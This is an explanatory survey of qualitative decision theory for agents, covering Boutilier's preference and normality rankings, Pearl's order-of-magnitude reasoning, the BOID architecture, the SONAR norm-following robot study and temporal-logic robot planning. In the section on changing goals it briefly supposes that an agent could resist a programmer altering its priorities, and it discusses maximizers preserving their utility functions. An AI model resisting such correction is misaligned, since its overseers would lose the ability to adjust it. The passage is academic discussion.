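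Suppose a hospital robot has to bring a patient breakfast before 7 o'clock, when the patient must start fasting for an operation. Delivering it at 6:55 is best, but delivering it at 7:05 is worse than not delivering it, because the operation might be postponed. A robot that earned 10 points for the delivery and lost 1 point per minute of lateness would still get 5 points at 7:05, so it would deliver the breakfast even if it was going to be late. The ranking "on time, then not at all, then late" gives the right decision. So would a numerical reward that scored a late delivery below no delivery. With either method, someone has to specify how a late delivery compares with no delivery.

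### Two rankings and an umbrella

*Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier, 1994) gives the agent two rankings of *possible worlds*, which are complete descriptions of how things could be. One ranks worlds by preference and the other by normality, or how much the agent would expect them. Both are preorders in which any two worlds can be compared and ties are allowed. The logic is called QDT, and *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory* (Boutilier, 1994) gives a shorter account of it.

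The preference ranking determines statements of the form $I(B \mid A)$, "ideally $B$, given $A$":

$$I(B \mid A) \ \text{ holds if and only if } \ \min(A, \leq_P) \subseteq \lVert B \rVert$$

Here $\min(A, \leq_P)$ is the set of most preferred worlds in which $A$ is true, and $\lVert B \rVert$ is the set of worlds in which $B$ is true. In other words, $B$ is true in all the best $A$-worlds. This is how Hansson and Lewis interpreted conditional obligation, and Boutilier proves that the logic captures Hansson's system. The ranking can represent a user's wishes, a moral code or a legal one. The ranking doesn't show what to do when an agent's desires conflict with its obligations, because it already combines both in one order.

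The normality ranking works the same way. $A \Rightarrow B$ means that $B$ is true in all the most normal $A$-worlds, so it expresses a *default*, such as "if it is cloudy, it normally rains".

The umbrella agent ranks its four worlds like this:

| Rank | Weather | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Dry | At home |
| 2 | Rain | With the agent |
| 3 | Dry | With the agent |
| 4 (worst) | Rain | At home |

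A rainy day with an umbrella ranks above a dry day with one, which may seem strange. Swapping ranks 2 and 3 wouldn't change any of the decisions below.

If the agent knows the weather will be dry, only ranks 1 and 3 are possible. Rank 1 is better, so the agent's goal is to leave the umbrella at home. If it knows it will rain, only ranks 2 and 4 are possible, and its goal is to take the umbrella. Both goals follow from the same ranking, so a programmer doesn't have to specify either one.

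Now suppose the agent knows only that it is cloudy. Using the default in its normality ranking, the agent concludes that it will rain, so it looks for the best rainy world and takes the umbrella. Without the normality ranking, it would fall into wishful thinking. It would choose the best cloudy world, a dry one with the umbrella at home, and leave the umbrella behind. If the weather office reports that the clouds will pass, the default no longer applies and the goal changes back.

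Neither taking the umbrella nor leaving it can be an unconditional goal for this agent under Wellman and Doyle's definition, because each is worse in one kind of weather. Boutilier thinks that very few goals would meet their standard, since even "Thou shalt not kill" has exceptions such as self-defence. His own definition requires only that a goal make things better when all else is *normal*, which is a weaker condition than all else being equal. Many more goals meet this condition, but achieving one can leave the agent worse off in abnormal circumstances, whereas achieving a goal that meets Wellman and Doyle's condition is better than not achieving it whatever the other circumstances are.

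### What people leave unsaid

A user can easily rank four possible worlds by hand, but 20 yes-or-no facts produce over a million possible worlds. In practice, the user states a few preferences and the program has to fill in the rest of the ranking.

Strict logic lets an agent infer little from stated preferences. In an example from Boutilier, a factory agent has been told that, ideally, a blemished part is painted. When it finds a blemished part going to a particular warehouse, it can't deduce that it should paint the part, because the user might have wanted an exception for that warehouse. Boutilier therefore borrows *System Z*, a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl designed for reasoning with defaults. System Z treats every world as being as good as the stated preferences allow. Since nobody mentioned the warehouse, the agent assumes that it doesn't matter and paints the part.

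The same assumption can have unwelcome results. Suppose a hospital robot has two unrelated preferences, to be quiet and to be on time. System Z puts the worlds where both hold at the top and all the others on the next level. Once the robot is late, a noisy arrival ranks no lower than a quiet one, so the robot has no reason to be quiet. Boutilier mentions repairs that count how many preferences a world violates. These would keep the late robot quiet, but they reintroduce numbers, and a plain count treats being noisy and being late as equally bad.

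A clearly stated preference can still be misleading. Suppose I tell my robot that I want an umbrella when it rains, but not when it rains and I drive to work. Under the logic, this implies that I would ideally walk in the rain. I have an umbrella in all the best rainy worlds. If I were driving in one of them, it would also be among the best worlds where it rains and I drive, and I have no umbrella in any of those. So I must be walking in all the best rainy worlds. Boutilier suggests that a person who talks like this may well prefer to drive but expects not to have the chance. People often build such expectations into what they say they want, and a robot has to recognise them before it can use the preference correctly.

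### Only what the agent can control

It would be absurd to give a robot the goal of preventing rain, even though the best world is dry. Boutilier divides the basic facts into those the agent can change directly, such as whether it has its umbrella, and those it can't, such as the weather. A proposition is *controllable* if, whatever the uncontrollable facts are, the agent could make it true and could also make it false. Only controllable propositions may be goals.

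This restriction isn't enough, because facts the agent *can* change also cause trouble. In an example from the 1993 paper, an office robot finds the thermostat set high. It knows that its owner normally wants the thermostat low, but that if it is high, he probably set it himself and wants it high. It also knows that if he stayed at home this morning, the caretaker probably turned it up and the owner still wants it low. The robot knows that he stayed at home, so it concludes that he wants the thermostat low. If it then looked for the best world consistent with everything it knows, it would consider only worlds in which the thermostat is high, so it would leave the thermostat alone.

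The solution is to use the present setting as evidence and then disregard it when choosing a goal. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Start with the known facts and add whatever is true in all the most normal worlds where they hold.
2. Keep only the beliefs about things the agent can't influence.
3. Find the most preferred worlds in which those beliefs are true.
4. Adopt as goals the controllable propositions that are true in all of these worlds.

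In the second step the robot drops "the thermostat is high" but keeps "he wants it low". It then turns the thermostat down.

Boutilier calls the treatment of action simplistic. Each action changes one fact and has no side effects, and the agent makes only one decision. Deriving goals is also circular, because an agent needs a goal before it can plan, but often has to try planning before it knows what it can achieve. Boutilier lets the agent begin with a rough idea of its abilities. If the planner can't find a way to achieve the goal, it reports the failure and the agent derives another goal.

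### Choosing without probabilities

So far the agent has had a belief about the weather. If it has no information and no default, both rain and dry weather remain possible, and each action has two possible outcomes. The agent can't compare the actions by expected utility because it has neither probabilities nor utilities. Boutilier offers two rules that use only the ranking.

*Maximax* compares the best outcome of each action. Leaving the umbrella leads to rank 1 at best and taking it to rank 2, so an optimistic agent leaves it. *Maximin* compares the worst outcomes, which are rank 4 for leaving the umbrella and rank 3 for taking it, so a cautious agent takes it. The four-step procedure is optimistic because, when beliefs about the weather are missing, it finds the best world that is still possible, as maximax does.

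Maximax may suit an agent whose partner controls the uncertain facts and wants to help, and maximin suits a game against an opponent. Neither case applies to rain, which no one controls. Boutilier therefore suggests that when several options have equally good worst cases, a cautious agent should choose among them by also comparing their better outcomes.

The cautious agent can also gather information. If a call to the weather office could rule out rain, it is worth considering because it might let the agent leave the umbrella at home. Boutilier defines an observation as having value if one of its possible results would change the decision. Two observations that have no value separately can have value together. However, the agent can't determine from the ranking whether the information justifies making the call.

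### A 1% and a 40% chance of rain

The agent decides what is normal before it considers what is at stake, and this can lead to bad decisions. Suppose it rains on 1% of days in one town and 40% in another. Dry days are more common in both, so a designer might give the agent the default "it is normally dry" in either town. The agent then believes it will be dry and leaves the umbrella at home every day in both towns. Maximin doesn't help, because it compares only outcomes that fit the agent's beliefs, which exclude rain.

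To see what this costs, we can invent utilities that fit the ranking:

| Action | If dry | If it rains | Expected utility, 1% rain | Expected utility, 40% rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 10 | 0 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Take the umbrella | 7 | 8 | 7.01 | 7.4 |

Leaving the umbrella is right in the first town but wrong in the second. With these utilities, the agent should take it when the chance of rain exceeds 3/11, or about 27%. The ranking and the default are the same in both towns, so reasoning from them alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

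Without the default, the cautious agent takes its umbrella every day in both towns. A careless designer could therefore produce an agent that always carries an umbrella where it hardly ever rains and never carries one where it rains on two days in five. Calling dry weather "normal" serves as a probability threshold, but nobody has to specify its value.

Boutilier recognises the general problem and illustrates it with a freeway. If people who run across normally reach the other side, and running saves five minutes, the agent runs. The possibility of being hit by a car never enters the decision. Boutilier also works out when such errors are tolerable. Suppose a default is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and $\Delta$ is the difference in utility between the best and worst worlds. The derived goal then falls short of the best available action by at most

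$$\varepsilon\,\Delta$$

In the umbrella example $\Delta$ is 10. The loss is at most 0.1 in the first town and 4 in the second, where the actual loss is 1.4. Boutilier intends $\varepsilon$ to be small, and on that reading "normally dry" would be a bad default for the second town. But an agent that stores only the order of worlds can't check whether $\varepsilon$ is small. On the freeway $\Delta$ is enormous, so the loss can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is very small.

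A second result shows that the derived goal is at least as good as any alternative when $(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta \geq \varepsilon\,\Delta$, where $\delta$ is the smallest gap in utility between neighbouring ranks. Here $\delta$ is 1, so the guarantee holds if the chance of rain is at most 1/11, or about 9%. The agent reasons qualitatively while it runs, but a designer who wants this guarantee has to estimate probabilities and utilities beforehand.

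### Pearl's orders of magnitude

In 1993 Pearl proposed a system that uses similar logic but ranks probabilities and utilities by order of magnitude. This makes a rough calculation of expected utility possible. As an illustration with powers of ten, suppose that carrying an umbrella for nothing is a nuisance of size $10^0$ and getting soaked is a harm of size $10^1$. A 1% chance of rain has size $10^{-2}$, and a 40% chance is closest to $10^0$. To multiply a probability by a harm, we add the exponents:

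- At 1%, the expected harm of leaving the umbrella is about $10^{-2+1} = 10^{-1}$. This is smaller than the nuisance, so the agent leaves it.
- At 40%, the expected harm is about $10^{0+1} = 10^1$. This is larger than the nuisance, so the agent takes it.

The same arithmetic explains why the agent stays off the freeway. If being hit has a probability of $10^{-4}$ and is $10^7$ times as bad as losing five minutes, the expected harm is about $10^3$ times the benefit. The estimates don't need to be precise, because the decision would be the same if either were wrong by a factor of ten.

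Comparing orders of magnitude doesn't settle close cases. At a 10% chance of rain, the expected harm and the nuisance are both $10^0$, so the agent has no reason to prefer either action. The method also requires someone to specify a crude exchange rate, namely that getting soaked is about ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella. Boutilier concedes that Pearl's system generally reaches stronger conclusions, but objects that it requires more information and isn't truly qualitative.

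That seems right as a description, though I don't think it is much of a criticism. The freeway example shows that an agent sometimes has to compare how likely something is with how bad it would be, and two unconnected rankings don't allow this. Boutilier's papers also look for ways to connect them. The 1993 paper mentions comparing degrees of belief with degrees of preference, and credits the suggestion to Pearl. The 1994 paper proposes learning from commands. If I order my robot to run across the street to save three minutes on my coffee, it can infer that the risk is also worth taking for an urgent courier delivery. My order gives it some information about how much risk I accept for a given benefit, although I stated no number and may not have thought about it very carefully.

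### Joining rankings and numbers

This research became known as *qualitative decision theory*. Researchers in the field try to support decisions with the kind of information people actually give, such as "I prefer investments in companies that respect the environment", and to combine it with numerical methods where needed.

An example from the field's literature shows why it matters to ask for the reasons behind a stated goal. A man called Aethelred tells a financial planner that he wants to retire at 60. The planner works out several scenarios, but Aethelred dislikes them all. When the planner asks why he chose 60, he can't give a compelling reason, and his reasons for keeping his salary and benefits are much stronger. He also learns that many people who retire early are restless and dissatisfied. He decides to put the question off for at least five years and to get more out of his present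 work.

A conventional planning program would have accepted Aethelred's goal, "retire at 60", and looked for a way to achieve it. A standard expected-utility calculation would have needed his probabilities and utilities before he had worked out what he wanted. Boutilier's agent could drop the goal if it learned that early retirement would leave him short of money. But its ranking of outcomes would stay the same, whereas part of what changed for Aethelred was the ranking itself. The theory gave much less guidance on how preferences should change than on how beliefs should.

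General preferences are easier to state, explain and revise, while numbers are better for settling trade-offs, which most practical decisions involve. A program could combine the two approaches by treating a person's qualitative statements as constraints, finding a utility function that satisfies them, and calculating with that function. If the result looks wrong, the person can correct a statement and the program can find a new function.

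The parcel robot in the station hall could work this way. Its owner says she would accept 8 extra seconds to avoid bumping into someone. Any penalty above 8 points per bump satisfies this, so the program might pick 9. Then building work makes the detour much longer, and the owner watches the robot push through the queue to save 10 seconds. Without knowing anything about penalties, she can say that she would also have accepted a delay of 10 seconds, or even a minute, and the program raises the penalty above 60. At the end of the 1990s, hardly anyone had studied how to build utility functions from general statements like hers, and there was still a large gap between the field's ideas and working applications.

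## Agents that weigh desires against obligations

Boutilier's agent has one ranking for both its wishes and its duties, whereas the agent in *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) has separate components for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. The order in which the agent consults these components determines which one prevails. The architecture is meant for an agent that has more input than it can handle and whose main problem is deciding which desires and obligations to follow, rather than how to fulfil them.

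### Beliefs, desires and intentions

BOID adds obligations to the beliefs, desires and intentions of a *BDI agent*. The BDI design is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people decide what to do. Beliefs represent how the agent expects the world to be, desires what it would like to bring about, and intentions what it has already decided to do. For the parcel robot, these might be "the lift is broken", "the parcel arrives by noon" and "take the ramp".

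Intentions make the agent's behavior more stable. A robot that has decided to take the ramp doesn't have to compare all the routes again whenever it gets new information. It keeps to its decision unless something makes the ramp impossible to use or gives it a reason to reconsider.

Broersen and colleagues call obligations the most controversial of the four components. Like Boella and colleagues, they represent norms explicitly because an agent can violate them, for instance when it has a stronger desire to do something else. The agent may also have to drop an obligation that conflicts with another.

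### From default rules to goals

Each component consists of *default rules*, which hold unless something contradicts them. The rule

$$\varphi \hookrightarrow w$$

means that an agent that has accepted $\varphi$ also accepts $w$, unless it has already accepted not-$w$. The umbrella agent's default about clouds and rain could be a belief rule, and "if a patient is asleep, be quiet" an obligation rule. The agent collects its conclusions in a set called an *extension*, as follows:

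1. It starts with its observations, which no rule can override.
2. It looks for rules whose condition is in the set and whose conclusion would add something new without contradicting the set. It picks the one with the highest priority.
3. It adds the conclusion and everything that follows from it logically.
4. It returns to step 2, and stops when no such rule is left.

A planner receives the finished set and looks for suitable actions. The goals are the items in the set that the agent still has to bring about. The architecture doesn't mark these items, so the planner has to separate them from facts such as "it is raining".

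The agent returns to step 2 because one conclusion can trigger another. In Chisholm's story, an obligation to help the neighbours would trigger the obligation to tell them. Broersen and colleagues also mention a desire to go to the dentist, which triggers the belief that the visit will hurt. The agent doesn't come to desire the pain just because it expects the visit to cause it.

### How the order defines an agent's type

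There are 24 ways to order the four components. Broersen and colleagues keep the six orders that start with beliefs, and call agents that use them *realistic*. Suppose an agent wants a long vacation but believes that it can't get time off work and that the vacation requires time off. If beliefs come first, the agent accepts that it won't go on vacation, which blocks the desire. If desires come first, it accepts both that it will go on vacation and that it can't get time off. The umbrella agent planned for a dry day because of the same kind of wishful thinking.

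An agent is *social* if its obligations take priority over its desires, and *selfish* if the reverse is true. It is *stable* if its earlier intentions take priority over both. The letters in the table list the components from highest to lowest priority.

| Order | Desire against obligation | When the agent gives up an earlier intention |
|---|---|---|
| BIOD | Social | For neither a desire nor an obligation (stable) |
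| BIDO | Selfish | For neither a desire nor an obligation (stable) |
| BOID | Social | For an obligation |
| BDIO | Selfish | For a desire |
| BODI | Social | For either (open-minded) |
| BDOI | Selfish | For either (open-minded) |

Even a social agent may therefore neglect an obligation. If a BIOD agent intends to go to the cinema and then learns that it ought to visit its mother, it goes to the cinema unless it reconsiders. The name "selfish" is also slightly misleading, because it describes where a motive is stored, not what the motive is. A hospital robot that broke visiting-hours rules because it desired to comfort a patient would count as selfish.

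### One conference and two hotels

In an example from the paper, an agent intends to go to a conference and wants to stay in a good hotel. It has an obligation not to spend too much, so it can have an expensive flight or a good hotel but not both. A secretary has already booked an expensive flight.

| Component | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Belief 1 | None | The flight is expensive |
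| Belief 2 | Not spending too much | Cheap flight and good hotel |
| Belief 3 | Not spending too much | Expensive flight and cheap hotel |
| Intention | None | Go to the conference |
| Obligation | Going to the conference | Don't spend too much |
| Desire | None | Good hotel |

(The program printed in the paper pairs the hotels with the wrong flights, so these rules follow the paper's description in words.)

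A BIOD agent and a BIDO agent both begin by accepting that the flight is expensive and that they will go to the conference. The BIOD agent then applies the obligation and accepts that it shouldn't spend too much. Belief 2 would contradict the expensive flight, so the agent applies belief 3 and concludes that it needs a cheap hotel, which blocks its desire for a good one. The BIDO agent applies the desire first, so its goal is a good hotel. The two agents have the same rules and observations, and differ only in the order in which they apply obligations and desires.

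The selfish agent's result in the paper doesn't quite follow from the procedure. Its final set contains the conference, the expensive flight and the good hotel, but not the obligation "don't spend too much". But nothing in the set contradicts that obligation, so the agent should accept it too, and it would then have a spending limit it can't keep. The designer could prevent this by adding the belief that an expensive flight and a good hotel together cost too much. A person would infer this from the other rules, but default rules work only from condition to conclusion, so the designer has to write the reverse inference separately.

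### Comparing consequences case by case

A fixed order ignores how much is at stake, which is also why the parcel robot would have given up an 8-hour saving to avoid one bump. A selfish agent would break a serious obligation for a slight preference, while a social agent would give up something very important to keep a trivial rule. If a social hospital robot had a desire to deliver urgent medicine and an obligation to keep off freshly mopped floors, it would wait for the floor to dry.

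Part of the problem comes from ranking all the rules in a component together. The basic procedure only requires each rule to have a priority, so a designer could put "don't injure anyone" above "deliver urgent medicine", and that above "keep off wet floors". This would give the right result in the hospital. However, the designer would still have to fix the order before knowing the situation, and the agent would still settle each conflict without considering what else follows from its choice.

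Broersen and colleagues discuss an example from Frank Dignum and others. Al has promised one task to Bob and another to Chris, and he can't do both. If he decides not to do Bob's task, he ought to tell Bob. The task may be trivial, but failing to tell Bob would make Al look unreliable. Al should therefore consider this duty before he chooses a task, even though it applies only if he decides not to do Bob's.

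For such cases, Broersen and colleagues let some rules have equal priority. The agent then works out several complete extensions, and another component chooses among them. They suggest several methods, including choosing at random and choosing the largest set, but concede that all have drawbacks. They suggest attaching losses and gains to the rules as a topic for further research.

In *Wat is a Joint Goal?*, Dastani and van der Torre (2002) describe an agent that chooses between decisions without using numbers. The agent uses its belief rules to predict the consequences of each decision. A desire rule is *unreached* if these consequences satisfy its condition but don't include its conclusion. One decision is at least as good as another if, for every desire rule that only the first decision leaves unreached, there is a higher-ranked rule that only the second leaves unreached.

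Their theory covers desires, not obligations, but the same comparison would work for Al if he ranked his obligations. He might, for example, rank telling Bob first, then Chris's task, then Bob's.

| Decision | Unreached obligations |
|---|---|
| Do Bob's task | Chris's task |
| Do Chris's task and tell Bob | Bob's task |
| Do Chris's task without telling Bob | Bob's task, telling Bob |

If Al can contact Bob, he should do Chris's task and tell Bob. If his phone is dead, he should do Bob's task instead. That leaves Chris's task undone, but doing Chris's task without telling Bob would be worse, because telling Bob ranks higher than doing Chris's task. If Al compared only the two tasks, he would choose Chris's task whether or not his phone worked.

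Dastani and van der Torre show that an agent that chooses in this way acts as if it were maximizing the set of goals it achieves. Because this is a set rather than a number, the result doesn't imply that the agent has a scalar utility. The comparison is lexicographic, so although the agent considers all the consequences, several small considerations can't outweigh a large one.

*A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) describes other work in which agents decide whether to comply with a norm by considering the benefits of complying and the expected costs of violating it, such as sanctions. Suppose a delivery robot could save 5 minutes by stopping in a fire lane, and a fine would be as bad for its owner as an hour's delay. If the chance of a fine is 5%, the expected cost is 3 minutes, so the robot stops there. If the chance is 10%, the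 expected cost is 6 minutes, so it doesn't. The robot considers only what is at stake for its owner, so its decision depends on how often inspectors come by and not on whether a fire engine might need the lane. A designer could add the expected harm to other people, but would then have to put a number on that too.

van Riemsdijk and colleagues separate the decision to adopt a norm from the task of complying with it. They argue that an agent can't simply add new norms to its beliefs, goals or rules while it is running, because it would be hard to ensure that it then complied. This is a difficulty for BOID, which represents obligations as one more set of rules. A robot that enters an unfamiliar building may encounter combinations of norms for which nobody has chosen an order.

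### Can such an agent change its goals?

Agents that adopt and drop goals don't fit a common picture of artificial intelligence, in which an agent always tries to maximize a single utility function and would never knowingly change it. Nick Bostrom's well-known example is a machine that maximizes the number of paper clips. The machine would reject an action that would make it maximize staples instead, because it would predict fewer paper clips as a result. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that a fully autonomous agent could change its goals, guided by its values.

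Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, responds that much of AI uses a different notion of a goal. In planning programs and *cognitive agents*, which include BDI programs, a goal is usually an achievement goal. The paper clip machine's goal would then be "enough paper clips" instead of "as many paper clips as possible". Once it has enough, the agent can move on to something else, and it doesn't need a final goal that all its other goals serve.

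The argument against changing goals therefore doesn't apply directly to a BOID agent, which has no total that a change of goal would reduce. Its goals already change with its observations. For example, if the airline replaced the expensive flight with a cheap one, the social agent could book the good hotel. Nothing in the architecture makes the agent resist a programmer who wants to put obligations before desires. But a designer could give it a desire to keep its present desires, and it might then try to prevent such a change.

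This flexibility is limited because the agent can only adopt goals that its rules produce. Dennis notes that researchers have no widely accepted mechanism for adding new goals to a cognitive agent or for deriving a new utility function for a utility maximizer. Values might be a source of new goals, but AI systems mostly use them to restrict goals. For instance, Ronald Arkin and others designed an "ethical governor" that can veto an autonomous weapon's choice of target if it violates the laws of war. The post office robot went slightly further because its value "be social" produced new goals through norms, but a programmer had written all the norms.

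Dennis also doubts that utility maximizers would always preserve their utility functions. They can't predict the world perfectly, so one might change its function by accident. A realistic agent has limited time and may settle for an action that is good enough, or avoid a risky action even if its expected utility is higher. It might also prefer every action that satisfies some logical condition to every action that doesn't, regardless of reward. Dennis thinks an agent like this might sometimes change its utility function deliberately. She accepts that one could describe all these methods as approximations to a single, very complicated utility function. But a designer who can't write that function down, or calculate with it, still needs another way to make the agent choose.

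### SONAR, a robot with vague norms

Many social norms contain vague terms, which default rules don't handle well. For example, people should keep an adequate distance in a conversation, but there is no exact number of metres at which a distance becomes adequate. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) combines a BDI agent with *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. A *membership function* gives the degree for each measurement. A distance of 2 metres might be "low" to degree 0.8 and "medium" to degree 0.2.

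SONAR first classifies the situation as personal, social or public. It applies fuzzy rules to data that a program collects from the robot's cameras and microphone five times a second. A short distance suggests a personal situation, as does a phrase like "don't tell anyone". The researchers wrote the norms beforehand, so the robot recognises when they apply rather than discovering them.

The BDI agent then applies obligations and prohibitions, each of which has a condition and a target. If someone is at a social distance and the robot hasn't greeted them, it is obliged to do so, and this becomes a goal. Until it has greeted them, it is prohibited from raising any other topic. Other rules determine how it carries out an action. In a personal situation, it speaks quietly. If it recognises that it is talking to a captain, it salutes, speaks formally and says "Sir".

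When several things need attention, the robot deals with greetings first, then commands such as "shut down", and ordinary replies last. This fixed order is much like BOID's, but it ranks behaviours instead of mental components. The researchers chose norms that would not conflict in the experiment, so the robot never had to weigh a desire against an obligation, or one obligation against another.

### Twenty-five conversations with a Nao

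In December 2022, 25 adults at Delft University of Technology each talked to two versions of a Nao robot in random order, for up to ten minutes per version. Both used the language model DialoGPT. One only replied to what people said, while the other also used SONAR's norms and could start topics itself. In both conversations, participants had to greet the robot, put on a captain's hat, tell it a secret, show interest in an object and say goodbye.

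| Task | Participants with whom the SONAR robot succeeded |
|---|---|
| Greeting | 96% |
| Captain's hat | 100% |
| Secret | 72% |
| Interest in an object | 52% |
| Goodbye | 64% |

These figures somewhat overstate the robot's performance, because they don't count the times it did the right thing at the wrong moment. It did so 11 times with the hat, because it treated people as captains as soon as it saw a hat, even one lying on the table. It also started talking about objects at the wrong moment 26 times. The norms were simple, but the robot often failed to tell whether their conditions held. Five participants never told it a secret, which lowered its score on that task even though the robot had made no error.

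Applying the norms took little extra time. The SONAR robot replied after 1.87 seconds on average and the other robot after 1.53 seconds. But the SONAR robot sometimes took much longer, especially when people were saying goodbye, and some of them left before it answered.

Participants rated the SONAR robot as more sociable, considerate and proactive, and enjoyed talking to it more. The largest difference was in how appropriate they found its behavior. The paper's abstract also reports higher trust in the robot, but the questionnaires showed no significant difference in trust. Participants were more willing to follow the SONAR robot's advice, but they did not rate it as significantly better at understanding social cues.

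Participants filled in two questionnaires after each conversation, and 21 of the 65 questions showed a significant difference in SONAR's favor. If the two versions had been equally good, chance would have produced about three such differences, so the overall advantage is probably real, though any one of the weaker results might not be. The tests could detect a significant advantage only for SONAR, but some participants preferred the other robot and found it more natural or easier to understand.

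The experiment can't show that the norms caused the improvement, because the SONAR robot also moved more expressively, asked questions and followed people's gaze. When participants described the difference in their own words, they most often said it was more active. A third version that started conversations and moved in the same way but had no norms would have helped separate these effects. Most participants were researchers or PhD students, and each came for a single session. The researchers developed the rules with the five tasks in mind, so the success rates may not carry over to other situations.

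### Learning what counts as a quiet voice

SONAR can also revise its norms, but Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad turned this off for the experiment because it would have required more time with each participant. They tested norm revision in a simulation instead. The robot starts with a rule such as "in situations that involve duty, speak at a low volume", and has to learn what "low" means in a particular society. After observing enough of these situations, it moves the center of the membership function toward the average volume it has measured and adjusts the width to reflect how much people vary.

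The researchers invented two societies and generated 1,000 observations for each run. When the robot needed 10 observations of a type of situation before revising a term, it made its first revision after 73 observations in total, and its errors soon fell. It usually located the centers well, even when the researchers gave it the wrong situation in a fifth of cases, but it was less accurate about the widths. The average error in the widths was smaller with the partly wrong information than with perfect information, and the paper doesn't explain why.

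The task was fairly easy, because the researchers generated the observations from the same rules they gave the robot. The robot only had to learn what the terms in these rules meant. It couldn't add a fuzzy rule or change an obligation or prohibition, so it would keep greeting people in a society where nobody greets strangers.

Coggins and Steinert's objection that common behaviour isn't necessarily good applies here too. If the nurses on a busy ward shout to one another, the robot will learn that a loud voice counts as "low" there. It would then shout around patients while still following its rule to speak quietly.

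## A cleaning robot with duties written in temporal logic

Most of the rules in BOID and SONAR concern the present moment, such as the duty to greet a person standing nearby. Other duties concern a whole course of events. A robot that ought to keep itself charged may do so for a week and then run out of power, so a single moment isn't enough to judge whether it has fulfilled this duty. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which dates from a 1977 paper by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, lets a designer state such duties exactly. A program can then search for a plan that fulfils them, or show that none exists.

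### Always, eventually and until

The tutorial *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) uses the example of a robot on an office floor that has to keep surveying the rooms, recharge between rounds and stay off a patch of epoxy flooring. The designer starts with *atomic propositions*, which are simple statements that are true or false at any moment, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". As the robot moves, the set of true propositions changes, and the sequence of these sets is called a *word*. For a robot that starts at its charger in the lab and then drives to the kitchen, the word begins {lab, charger}, {lab}, {kitchen}.

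An LTL formula is true of some words and false of others. It can contain "and", "or" and "not", and also these temporal operators:

- $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ ("always") means that $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.
- $\mathbf{F}\varphi$ ("eventually") means that $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ ("until") means that $\psi$ holds now or at some later step, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.
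- $\mathbf{X}\varphi$ ("next") means that $\varphi$ holds at the next step.

The robot's three duties can then be written as follows:

$$\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,\textit{kitchen} \qquad\quad \mathbf{G}(\textit{lowBattery} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\textit{charger}) \qquad\quad \mathbf{G}\neg\textit{epoxy}$$

The formula $\mathbf{F}\,\textit{kitchen}$ would require only one visit. With $\mathbf{G}$ in front, there must always be another visit to come, so the robot has to keep going back. The charging formula requires a trip to the charger whenever the battery is low, and the last formula requires the robot to stay off the epoxy. "Until" can put tasks in order. For example, $\neg\textit{kitchen}\;\mathbf{U}\;\textit{charger}$ requires the robot to stay out of the kitchen until it has been to the charger.

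Small differences in a formula can change what it permits. The tutorial prints the epoxy rule as $\neg\mathbf{G}\,\textit{epoxy}$, which means "not always on the epoxy". A robot could drive across the epoxy every day and still obey that rule, as long as it got off once. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so a robot with a low battery could wait a year to charge without breaking the charging rule. A related language, *signal temporal logic*, adds time limits, such as $\mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}$ for "within 60 seconds".

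All of these formulas are qualitative goals, and they are strict. One of the tutorial's example routes briefly leaves the wifi router's range, which breaks the rule "always stay within range" just as a route with no reception at all would.

### From a formula to a plan

Suppose the robot can drive between the charger and the lab, and between the lab and the kitchen. A strip of epoxy also connects the kitchen directly to the charger. The robot must keep returning to the kitchen and the charger and never touch the epoxy. Tumova and colleagues describe a method with four steps.

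First, a program translates the formula into a *Büchi automaton*, a finite-state machine that reads an endless word. The automaton for this example needs four states. The table shows how the next state depends on where the robot is.

| Current state | Kitchen | Lab | Charger | Epoxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen due | Charger due | Kitchen due | Kitchen due | Failed |
| Charger due | Charger due | Charger due | Round complete | Failed |
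| Round complete | Charger due | Kitchen due | Kitchen due | Failed |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The automaton accepts a word if it passes through "round complete" infinitely often. One step on the epoxy sends it to "failed", which it can never leave, so it cannot accept the word.

Second, the program combines the automaton with the map of the floor. Each state of the combined model, called the *product*, consists of a place and an automaton state. The automaton state gives the robot the memory it needs. When the robot is in the lab, it should drive on to the kitchen if the kitchen is due and turn back if the charger is due. A policy that depended only on location would do the same thing in both cases.

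Third, the program searches the product for a path that leads into a loop containing "round complete". Here the loop is kitchen, lab, charger, lab, and back to the kitchen. The shortcut over the epoxy isn't part of any such loop. Fourth, the program removes the automaton states from the path, leaving a list of moves for the robot.

If the search finds no loop, no plan satisfies the formula, at least in the model. If it finds several, a designer who wants short rounds can choose the shortest. Since all of these loops satisfy the formula, this choice doesn't sacrifice any of the duties.

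### Certainty, probability 1 and the best available chance

So far every move has had a predictable result. When chance is involved, "the plan satisfies the formula" can mean three different things:

- *Certain satisfaction* means that the plan succeeds whatever happens.
- *Satisfaction with probability 1* means that failure is possible but has a probability of zero.
- The *highest achievable probability* is the best chance of success that any policy offers.

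Suppose the kitchen door sticks on some attempts, independently of the others. A robot that keeps trying will get through with probability 1, but it isn't certain to, because the door could in principle stick every time. This is true whether the door sticks on one attempt in ten or nine in ten.

Certain satisfaction and satisfaction with probability 1 are therefore still qualitative. In a model with finitely many states, they depend on which moves are possible, not on how likely those moves are. The highest achievable probability does depend on these likelihoods. If one route to the kitchen carries a 5% risk of slipping onto the epoxy and another carries a 1% risk, the best chance of a safe trip is 99%.

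Calculating this probability usually requires a different kind of automaton, which can be much larger than a Büchi automaton. The program searches the product for groups of states that the robot can stay in forever while satisfying the formula. The highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching one of these groups.

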